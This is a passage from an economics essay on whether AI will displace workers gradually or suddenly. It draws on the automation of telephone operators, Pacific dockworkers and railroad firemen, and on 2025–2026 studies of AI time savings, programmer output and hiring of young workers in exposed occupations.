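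Output per hour is a better guide to whether firms are cutting surplus staff, because it rises when they do. In 11 of the 12 industries where Figura and Wascher found falling demand, productivity growth sped up as employment growth slowed. They attributed this to the least efficient firms shrinking most, but cutting surplus staff inside each firm would produce the same industry figures.

### AI and the next recession

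After a weak jobs report in August 2025, Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, wrote that in the next recession firms might adopt AI so quickly and widely that it displaced workers on a large scale. According to Axios, he reasons, like Koenders and Rogerson, that firms can reorganize more cheaply in a slump. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had said in July that AI could change what the Fed regards as full employment, though she did not tie this to a recession. No recession had tested Tasci's prediction by late 2026.

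Tasci is referring to nonroutine mental work, such as that of managers, analysts and programmers. Past recessions offer little precedent for large losses of these jobs. Employment in them rose by about 80 percent relative to the population between 1967 and 2017, and recessions only interrupted the growth. To predict that a recession will bring large job losses among analysts, one has to assume that AI will make their jobs behave like those of machine operators and that their employers will respond as manufacturers did. The first assumption is plausible for parts of the work. The second is less certain, because even office support jobs followed the business cycle much more weakly than machine operators' jobs did.

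If the old pattern carried over, it would greatly change when the jobs were lost. Suppose AI removes 100 of an occupation's 1,000 jobs over a decade that includes one eight-month recession, the length of the one in 2001. Adding six months on either side gives a 20-month window. If the losses were spread evenly, about 17 would fall in that window, but at Jaimovich and Siu's 88 percent, 88 would. Some of those workers would have lost their jobs in the slump even without AI, but would find afterwards that nobody was hiring for those jobs.

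Tasci warns that the usual remedies for a recession, lower interest rates and government spending, would then have to deal with a new kind of unemployment. They can bring back customers, but an employer that has learned to serve them with fewer people may not hire. However, the recovery from 2020 suggests that when demand is strong enough, employers take back even the workers whom earlier recessions had pushed out for good.

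## How earlier automation removed jobs

The studies of routine jobs follow whole occupations, so they cannot show how long an employer kept people after a machine could do their work. The cases of telephone operators, dockworkers and railroad firemen show this more clearly, because in each one a single technology took over much of one job. Their employers faced limited competition, so Leibenstein would have expected the jobs to last. They did last, but for different reasons. AT&T kept its telephone operators because it installed the machines slowly. The railroads kept firemen even after switching to locomotives that had no fire to tend.

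### Telephone operators

Telephone callers once told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that eventually let callers make the connection themselves by turning a dial. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Its share of telephones with dials rose to 32 percent by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the company did not convert its last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, until 1978.

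*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's records to explain why this took 89 years. For much of the first three decades the machines were not good enough. AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor improved the service. In 1917 its engineers concluded that dialing would pay in large cities and expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent.

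Replacing telephone operators required many other changes. Operators also timed calls and wrote the tickets used to bill customers. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not dial the name until AT&T put letters on the dial beside the numbers. Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialing, and some exchanges needed new buildings.

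In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, every activity, such as billing, depends on one shared task, switching calls. For example, billing might cost $80 when people do both the billing work and the switching. Each machine saves $15, but having machines and people work together adds $20. A firm that automates only the switching then pays $85. Automating both lowers the cost to $50, but the firm has to buy machines for every activity as well as for switching. A small exchange handled too few calls to recover that investment.

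Large cities also gained more per customer from dial service. An area with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible pairs of callers, so connecting calls by hand became more complicated as a city grew. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of cities outside the largest 500.

AT&T's lack of competition explains less of its delay in automating than one might expect. Regulators capped its return on capital, so it could use new equipment to justify higher prices, which gave it a reason to automate sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that rivals would have split the market, leaving each company with fewer calls to cover the cost of the machines. Yet a few independent companies adopted Strowger's switch years before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. Britain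 converted its exchanges between 1912 and 1976 and Australia between 1912 and 1991, but the state ran the telephones in both countries, so neither shows how fast a competitive industry would have automated.

AT&T was short of qualified operators during these decades, and those it had were busy until the day their exchange changed over.

### The day a city switched to dialing

Telephone exchanges spent two or three years preparing to switch from manual to mechanical operation. Workers then made the change within a few minutes by cutting the wires to the switchboards and connecting the machines. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates the change in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people, most of which switched all at once. The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Neighboring cities could switch many years apart. Lawrence,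 Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, in March 1939.

National employment changed much more slowly. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The number rose during the first decade of automation because the network was growing and most cities still had switchboards.

AT&T could not rely on attrition alone to avoid dismissals, even though company memos put operator turnover at up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring three years before the change would have kept only about 22 percent of its operators, roughly as many as it would need afterwards. But it needed a full staff to connect calls until the last day, so it had to keep hiring, and it used temporary workers in the final months. Attrition works at the example firm because AI reduces the work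 a little each year, but it helps much less when the work stays constant and then disappears overnight.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 telephone operators to the next census, ten years later, using family trees from a genealogy website because most women changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women in the same neighborhoods and with operators in cities that still had switchboards. Operators whose city had automated its switchboards were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and few had found other work in the telephone industry.

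Women who started work after the switch to dialing fared better. Dialing eliminated about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly hired, but their employment rate did not change. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any locally before. More also worked in restaurants, which paid less and drew mainly women aged 20 or younger. Wages did not clearly fall, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a 10 percent change. In the cities the early Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

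### Dockworkers and the 1960 agreement

Before containers, gangs of longshoremen loaded ships a few crates, sacks or barrels at a time. A container is a steel box that a factory can fill and a crane can lift from a truck onto a ship. One union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), represented dockworkers on the US Pacific coast. Its contracts and customs limited the size of each load, fixed the size of gangs and required dockworkers to handle some cargo more than once.

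In October 1960 the union gave up many of these restrictions in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). The association bargained for the coast's shipping and cargo-handling companies, which gained the right to use labor-saving machines and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". The agreement gave no protection to practices such as "four-on four-off", in which half the gang rested while the other half worked. It set a minimum gang of nine for general cargo, including a gang boss, and 13 if the men loaded the ship by hand. Stowing the cargo by machine could therefore cut a gang from 13 men to nine.

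In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed minimum weekly pay only to the existing fully registered workforce, "minus attrition". It paid only when the new methods, rather than a slump in trade, had reduced the men's hours. If the money ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion.

The fund totaled $29 million. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, from an archive of San Francisco history, estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, so the workers received about a seventh as much as the employers saved. The union's leaders accepted the agreement because they thought they could not resist the machines forever, and they had few allies in government or the wider labor movement.

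The ore miners and mine owners had failed for decades to make a bargain like this, perhaps because neither side trusted the other to keep it. The dock agreement put safeguards in writing. The union and the employers ran the fund together, an arbitrator settled disputes, and the employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day the union stopped work in breach of the deal.

The agreement only postponed the conflict over jobs. By 1971, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*, containers had "sharply reduced work opportunities". About 15,000 dockworkers went on strike for 134 days in total. They wanted a guaranteed week's pay and control over filling and emptying containers, work that members of another union, the Teamsters, were also doing in inland warehouses. In 1972 the dockworkers won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and 18 hours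 for a lower class. The 1973 contract, which covered 13,000 workers, allowed the registered workforce to shrink only through attrition, unless both sides agreed that circumstances were unusual. These worker counts begin too late to show how many jobs the docks lost in the 1960s.

The guarantee would have paid for a slow decline in work but not a collapse. The employers' liability was $5.2 million a year, or about $350 per worker. At $4.50 an hour, the rate for some dock work in 1970, that would have covered about 77 hours, or roughly two weeks of guaranteed pay. The guarantee also could not keep work on the docks. The 1972 contract taxed containers that outsiders packed or emptied within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal that May. Registered workers still have a weekly guarantee, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, and the union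 now accepts that robots will replace some equipment operators.

Without such a bargain, London lost container traffic to other ports. From 1968 to 1970 its dockers refused to handle containers at new berths in Tilbury, so shipping lines unloaded on the Continent and at Felixstowe, then a small English port outside London's control. Felixstowe is now Britain's largest container port. A union could protect jobs at one port only if ships had nowhere else to go, so it mattered that the ILWU bargained for the whole Pacific coast.

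The American evidence is less clear. The trade publication Air Freight News (2023) says the 1960 agreement helped West Coast ports grow, while union resistance held back East and Gulf Coast ports. But trade with Asia would have favored the Pacific coast anyway, and New York's dockworkers made their own deal in the mid-1960s, accepting smaller gangs in return for a guaranteed annual income.

### Firemen without a fire

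Firemen tended the fires on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have no fire, and American railroads had finished replacing steam with diesel by 1959. In 1963 about 33,000 firemen were still working on diesel freight and yard trains, according to Time, which called the practice "featherbedding", meaning spreading out work to create jobs. Their duties now included inspecting the engine, and their unions said that trains were safer with them aboard. In a court case on the legal database vLex, the railroads replied that the head brakeman, who also rode in the cab, already gave the engineer any help he needed.

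In February 1962 a presidential commission agreed with the railroads, finding that freight and yard trains only rarely needed a fireman for safety, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). But the unions could threaten to stop the country's trains. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration in peacetime for the first time, and the arbitrators ruled that 90 percent of the firemen's jobs should be eliminated. Both union members of the board dissented, according to The Harvard Crimson (1963).

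The arbitrators ordered the railroads to remove the jobs through attrition rather than dismiss all those men at once, to spare thousands of employees hardship. But Congress had limited the award to two years, and the dispute continued. The National Mediation Board's *PEB 177 Report*, by a later presidential board, describes it as "punctuated by recurrent national crises". In 1985, 26 years after the last steam locomotives had gone, another board recommended ending the remaining 5,000 or so jobs, again by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

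If the two counts cover the same kind of job, the number of firemen fell by about 8 percent a year between 1963 and 1985, the same rate at which people leave the example firm. The arbitrators judged nearly 30,000 of the firemen to be surplus in 1963, which makes this by far the clearest case of slack among the three. Telegraphers at the Southern Pacific railroad won even stronger protection. Time's *An End to Featherbedding* reports that the railroad virtually guaranteed their jobs until they died or retired.

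### Gradual for the country, sudden in one place

| | Telephone operators | Pacific dockworkers | Railroad firemen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' market power | Strong, under a regulated near-monopoly | Moderate, because some cargo could use other coasts | Moderate, because regulation limited competition but trucks took freight |
| Workers' bargaining strength | Weak | Strong enough to close the coast's ports | Strong enough to stop trains nationwide |
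| Who bore most of the loss | Older operators | People who were not fully registered or whom employers never hired | People whom railroads never hired |
| Pace across the country | Six decades | Years of gradual decline | More than two decades |
| Pace in one place | Minutes | Uneven, with some ports losing work faster | Gradual, as men left |

Bargaining strength explains the differences between the three groups better than market power does. AT&T had the most market power, but its operators had little protection once it chose to automate. Company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s. The firemen's employers faced more pressure from competitors, yet most of the men could stay until they chose to leave. Leibenstein's model covers how hard an owner has to look for savings, but not whether workers can stop the owner from making them.

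Slack softened the change only for the railroad firemen and, in a more limited way, for the dockworkers. In both cases employers paid for people they did not need, and the jobs disappeared as those people left. Younger people lost the chance to fill those jobs, and future locomotive engineers also lost the usual way to learn their trade, which was to work as a fireman.

Local jobs can disappear suddenly without much effect on national figures when employers install equipment one place at a time. Dial telephone service reached Lawrence and Lowell 14 years apart, so the two cities' losses fell in different years' statistics. Nationally, Deming, Ong and Summers find in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Their measure tracks changes in the mix of jobs, so it cannot show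 whether an operator who lost her job at 40 found another.

### What AI shares with these technologies

As with the telephone switch, a task can be hard to automate with AI when many other tasks depend on it. Feigenbaum and Gross note that firms have adopted AI quickly for narrow problems such as detecting fraud, and more slowly for complex work such as developing drugs. An insurer that lets AI assess claims but still requires three people to approve each one may find its costs rising, like the firm whose costs rose from $80 to $85. But unlike Strowger's switch, which could not write bills, the same AI system can often do some of the connected work too.

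AI is also much cheaper to install. AT&T had to rebuild its network exchange by exchange, while a firm can connect to an AI system over the internet and pay for what it uses. A small office therefore doesn't have to wait decades for the technology to become worth buying, as Catalina Island did. Job losses could still be spread out because some firms reorganize faster than others, but equipment costs would spread them out less than they did for telephone operators.

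Feigenbaum and Gross think that most occupations now at risk will disappear more gradually than local telephone operators did, which would give young people more time to choose other careers. That seems right where AI takes over parts of many different jobs, but it is less convincing for call centers, where a company could switch most of its calls to an AI system on a single day. The comparison matters because the share of working women whose jobs were exposed to dialing was about the same as the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service workers.

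Most office workers also have no union strong enough to delay the change. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and few could stop a national service as the firemen could. If managers decide to act, these workers' position is closer to the operators' than to the firemen's.

The young women who would have been operators could also find other office work, because firms wanted more typists and secretaries and dialing did not reduce that demand. AI can answer calls, write letters and keep records, so a customer service worker who loses her job may find that the most similar office jobs are disappearing too.

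## Where the gains from AI have gone so far

An office can't count the labor AI saves the way a railroad could count the firemen it no longer needed, because nobody records the minutes a clerk saves on a letter. If the clerk rests during those minutes, AI has added to the firm's slack. She may instead produce more, or the firm may find it can manage with fewer clerks. Researchers have looked for the saved time by asking workers and executives, and by examining pay records and computer code.

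### What Korean workers say they do with the time

The best evidence that AI adds to slack comes from South Korea. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took, and how much workers now produced, taking their earlier output as 100. The 37 percent who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported working 3.8 percent less time. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent, or the working time of 14 people in a firm of 1,000.

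The time people saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with the gains in output they reported. If they had used the saved time to produce more, those who saved the most should have reported the largest gains. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, which makes sense for a salaried employee whose employer expects a fixed amount of work. Among people whose output had changed by the same amount, those who saved more time were happier with their jobs.

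These are people's own estimates, and few can accurately recall how long a report took them a year ago. Random errors in either answer weaken the measured correlation, so the true link between saved time and output may be stronger. About half of users reported saving almost no time, while a minority reported savings of more than 20 percent. More than a third said their output had fallen since they began using AI, which is surprising for a technology that saves time. Some of them blamed their inexperience with the tools.

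The rise in leisure doesn't fully account for the time saved either. Among users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, whereas a saving of 3.8 percent is an hour and a half. The other hour must have gone into different tasks or shorter days, or it was never saved. Even if all the time saved had gone to leisure, AI would have added 14 surplus staff to the 100 that the example firm already had. Both the soft-landing and the backlog arguments assume this kind of slack, but there would have to be far more of it for either to matter much.

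### Denmark's pay records

Danish workers gave a very different answer. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Of those who used chatbots, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

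The wording of the survey questions may explain some of the difference. The Korean survey calculated leisure from people's reports of total and active hours, while the Danish one asked directly what they did with the time they saved. People are often reluctant to tell a government statistics office that they rest at work, so the Danish figure for leisure is probably too low.

Some of the time AI saved went into new work that it created. About 8 percent of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools had taken on new tasks because of them. The share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted them. Checking AI's output and ensuring that its use complied with the rules made up 35 percent of these new tasks. Teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, and 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because their students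 used one.

Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2024 the two groups' earnings and hours had not diverged, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Total hours, hiring and departure rates changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces.

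This is good evidence that AI had not displaced many Danish workers by the end of 2024. It doesn't show whether slack had grown, because the records contain paid hours, not how workers spent them. An accountant who finishes at three and reads the news until five looks the same there as one who takes on another client. A margin of 2 percent is also too wide to rule out job cuts as large as the whole saving Koreans reported.

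The one change in the records was that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. If AI helps people find better jobs elsewhere, it also lets a firm with surplus staff shrink faster without dismissing anyone. But few people had moved, and many of them may have started using chatbots because they were new to the work.

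### Use that managers may not see

Much of this chatbot use started without employers' involvement. Among Danish workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots, supply them or offer training, about 41 percent had used one at work and 7 percent did so every day. Only about 6 percent of employers explicitly banned chatbots, so most of this use was unofficial but not forbidden. The survey did not ask whether workers hid it.

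Employees can hide the time they save with AI more easily than they can hide using it. A manager who knows that her staff use AI still sees only the finished report, and an employee who is worried about her job has reason to keep quiet about how long it took. Employers do seem to influence how much people use AI. Where they encouraged staff to use chatbots, provided them and offered training, 93 percent of workers had used one, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet these workplaces had not cut hours or staff either.

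Executives report little gain from AI so far, as we would expect if workers were keeping the gains to themselves. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported none on sales per employee. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29 percent, about a fifth of the time saving that Korean workers reported. This gap between workers' and executives' accounts could come from hidden slack, but it could also come from workers overestimating their savings or using the time to do better work that customers don't pay extra for.

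Executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, so the gain would split about evenly between more output and fewer staff. At a firm of 1,000, a 0.7 percent cut is seven jobs, about as many as the example firm loses to quits and retirement in a month. British executives who expected job cuts thought two-thirds of the cuts would come from hiring fewer people, although Yotzov and colleagues asked only a small part of the British sample about this.

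These answers suggest a soft landing. The same executives have forecast their own firms' sales and employment fairly accurately a year ahead, but they have no such record for AI, and their expectations are shifting. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8 percent over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4 percent. Workers are more hopeful, and American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. A British government survey cited in Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026) also found little effect so far, with only 4 percent of firms that use AI reporting that they had reduced staff.

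The Danish and Korean surveys predate capable AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out a long task with little supervision. Their respondents mostly typed questions into chatbots. The executives answered their survey when much better agents were arriving, but they were describing the previous three years. So we can't use any of these three surveys to estimate how much slack agents create.

### A company that demanded the gain

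Programmers have used agents longer than most workers, and one employer has pushed hard to benefit from them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) the company accepted from each engineer every month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

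The company reached the target in the tenth month.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Days a month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
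| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The change in output tied to the date of the announcement was only about 10 percent, which suggests that the developers had no large reserve of idle time for the demand to put to use immediately. Output rose mainly as each developer used AI, by about 12 percent at first and then further with practice. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though productive people may have used AI more. Allowing for everything that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everybody at once, and they cannot say how much of it was due to better AI.

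At this employer, the gains from AI went into more output rather than slack, and the company does not seem to have cut developers. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number per developer doubled, which implies that about 50 percent more people were submitting them, including managers who had gone back to writing code. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But conditions there were close to ideal for raising output, because the company set no limit on spending and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, AI raised output by only 12 percent, which could be due to chance. Spending on one tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, also rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of more than $10,000 a year.

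The developers who checked other people's code had no spare time. The number of reviewers grew by half while the work tripled, so each reviewer's load doubled, and the company kept up by handing reviews to AI and approving more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, although slower damage could take years to appear. Elsewhere, 78 percent of the 239 people who answered the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common.

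### More code than software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains beyond pull requests to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work alone, multiplied the lines of code a developer produced by 17. It also raised the number of commits, the bundles of changes that developers record, by 180 percent. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

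Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong this effect is:

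releases = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Suppose code and human work both start at 1, so that releases are also 1. If AI raises code to 2.8 and human work stays the same, releases rise to 1.24. Doubling the code to 5.6 raises them only to 1.26, and no amount of code could take them much higher. But if code stays at 2.8 and the firm increases human work by half, by moving some of its programmers to reviewing and launching, releases reach 1.80.

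AI can therefore save one group of workers time without making them surplus. A firm whose programmers have spare time may be short of reviewers, and it gains much more by moving programmers into review than by dismissing them. This supports the soft-landing argument, as long as customers want the extra software.

So far, the gains from AI don't seem to have increased the use of new apps. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of these stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. People take time to find new apps, so use may rise later, and the data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

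A firm can have surplus labor even when its employees are busy. If a developer uses AI to write twice as much code for an app that nobody opens, the extra code earns the firm nothing. AI has made part of her time surplus, but a manager who counts pull requests will see only that she is producing more. Slack of this kind could build up unnoticed and then become obvious when sales fall, as Levanon expects.

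Both coding studies include agents, but their data end in spring 2026, and developers have had better agents since then. AI has also advanced furthest in programming, so work in an insurer's office may change more slowly.

### Young people in exposed jobs

If firms deal with surplus staff by hiring less, the loss should fall on people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks them using US payroll records from the company ADP, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could help with. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025.

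Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others, which together produce the 19 percent gap (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and pay hardly changed. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Most important for slack, employers seem to have hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

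Oi's model, in which hiring stops before layoffs begin, predicts this when the value of labor falls a little. But that value could have fallen for reasons other than AI, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates. They found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate increases in forty years and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Firms could hardly have reorganized around AI so fast. Postings for junior jobs also fell no more than postings for senior ones.

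Iscenko and Curto Millet show why a general hiring freeze would seem to target young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25 percent, because its oldest quarter turns 26 and no newcomers replace them. The older age groups stay the same size.

In the same imaginary occupation, workers aged 22 to 25 would be about 9 percent of the staff, so the 19 percent shortfall among them equals about 1.7 percent of all jobs there. Workers in general say AI saves them a similar share of their hours. If AI did cause the shortfall, employers in exposed occupations may already have used part of the saved time to hire fewer people, leaving fewer delayed job losses for the next recession.

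Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in it not being blamed for job losses. Still, their argument about timing is strong, and their opponents partly accept it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), which controlled for everything that changed at each firm from month to month. With those controls, the fall in young people's employment became significant only in 2024, so they think other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier drop. But they doubt that interest rates explain the rest, because the best available estimates suggest that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. However, these estimates use broad groups of occupations and do not separate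 young workers from older ones.

The gap has also widened since interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone. But in August, Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed reasons to doubt their result. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for overall changes in each firm's hiring also now depend more on how the calculation is set up. Interest rates and overhiring probably explain much of the drop in 2022 and 2023, and AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2024.

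The Danish records give the most direct check because they identify which workplaces encouraged AI use. Young people's share of employment fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, but it fell no faster at the 43 percent of workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even the largest effect at those workplaces that is consistent with the data would account for only 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the fall. This comparison would miss firms that don't yet use AI but have stopped hiring because they expect it to reduce their needs later. The records also end before capable agents were available, so they can't rule out an effect in 2025 or 2026.

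Evidence from household surveys is mixed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations, although the government survey they used is much smaller than the ADP data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the most recent evidence, using data from the same survey through September 2026. It finds a relative decline for people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, but its measure of sensitivity to interest rates works too poorly to rule out interest rates as the cause.

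Over the same period, the share of all people aged 22 to 25 with a job barely changed, from 72.3 percent in the first ten months of 2022 to 72.0 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. Many who might have become junior programmers or claims clerks must have found other work, as young women did when their towns no longer needed telephone operators. The figures don't show whether the other jobs paid as well.

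### Call centers

Customer service is where AI could most easily take over a whole job, so sudden losses should appear there early. In the United States, ADP records show that the number of young customer service workers fell while the number of older ones stayed relatively stable or grew, according to SIEPR. A call center that had dismissed everyone whose calls AI could answer would have lost older staff too.

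Young people's employment in customer support fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no clear difference between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. Their estimates for a single occupation are imprecise and end in December 2024.

A call center can also shrink without laying anyone off. If it needs 2 percent fewer people each year and 8 percent leave, as at the example firm, it fills only three of every four vacancies. Existing staff keep their jobs, but the youngest age group shrinks because it depends most on new hires. That would produce the pattern in the ADP records.
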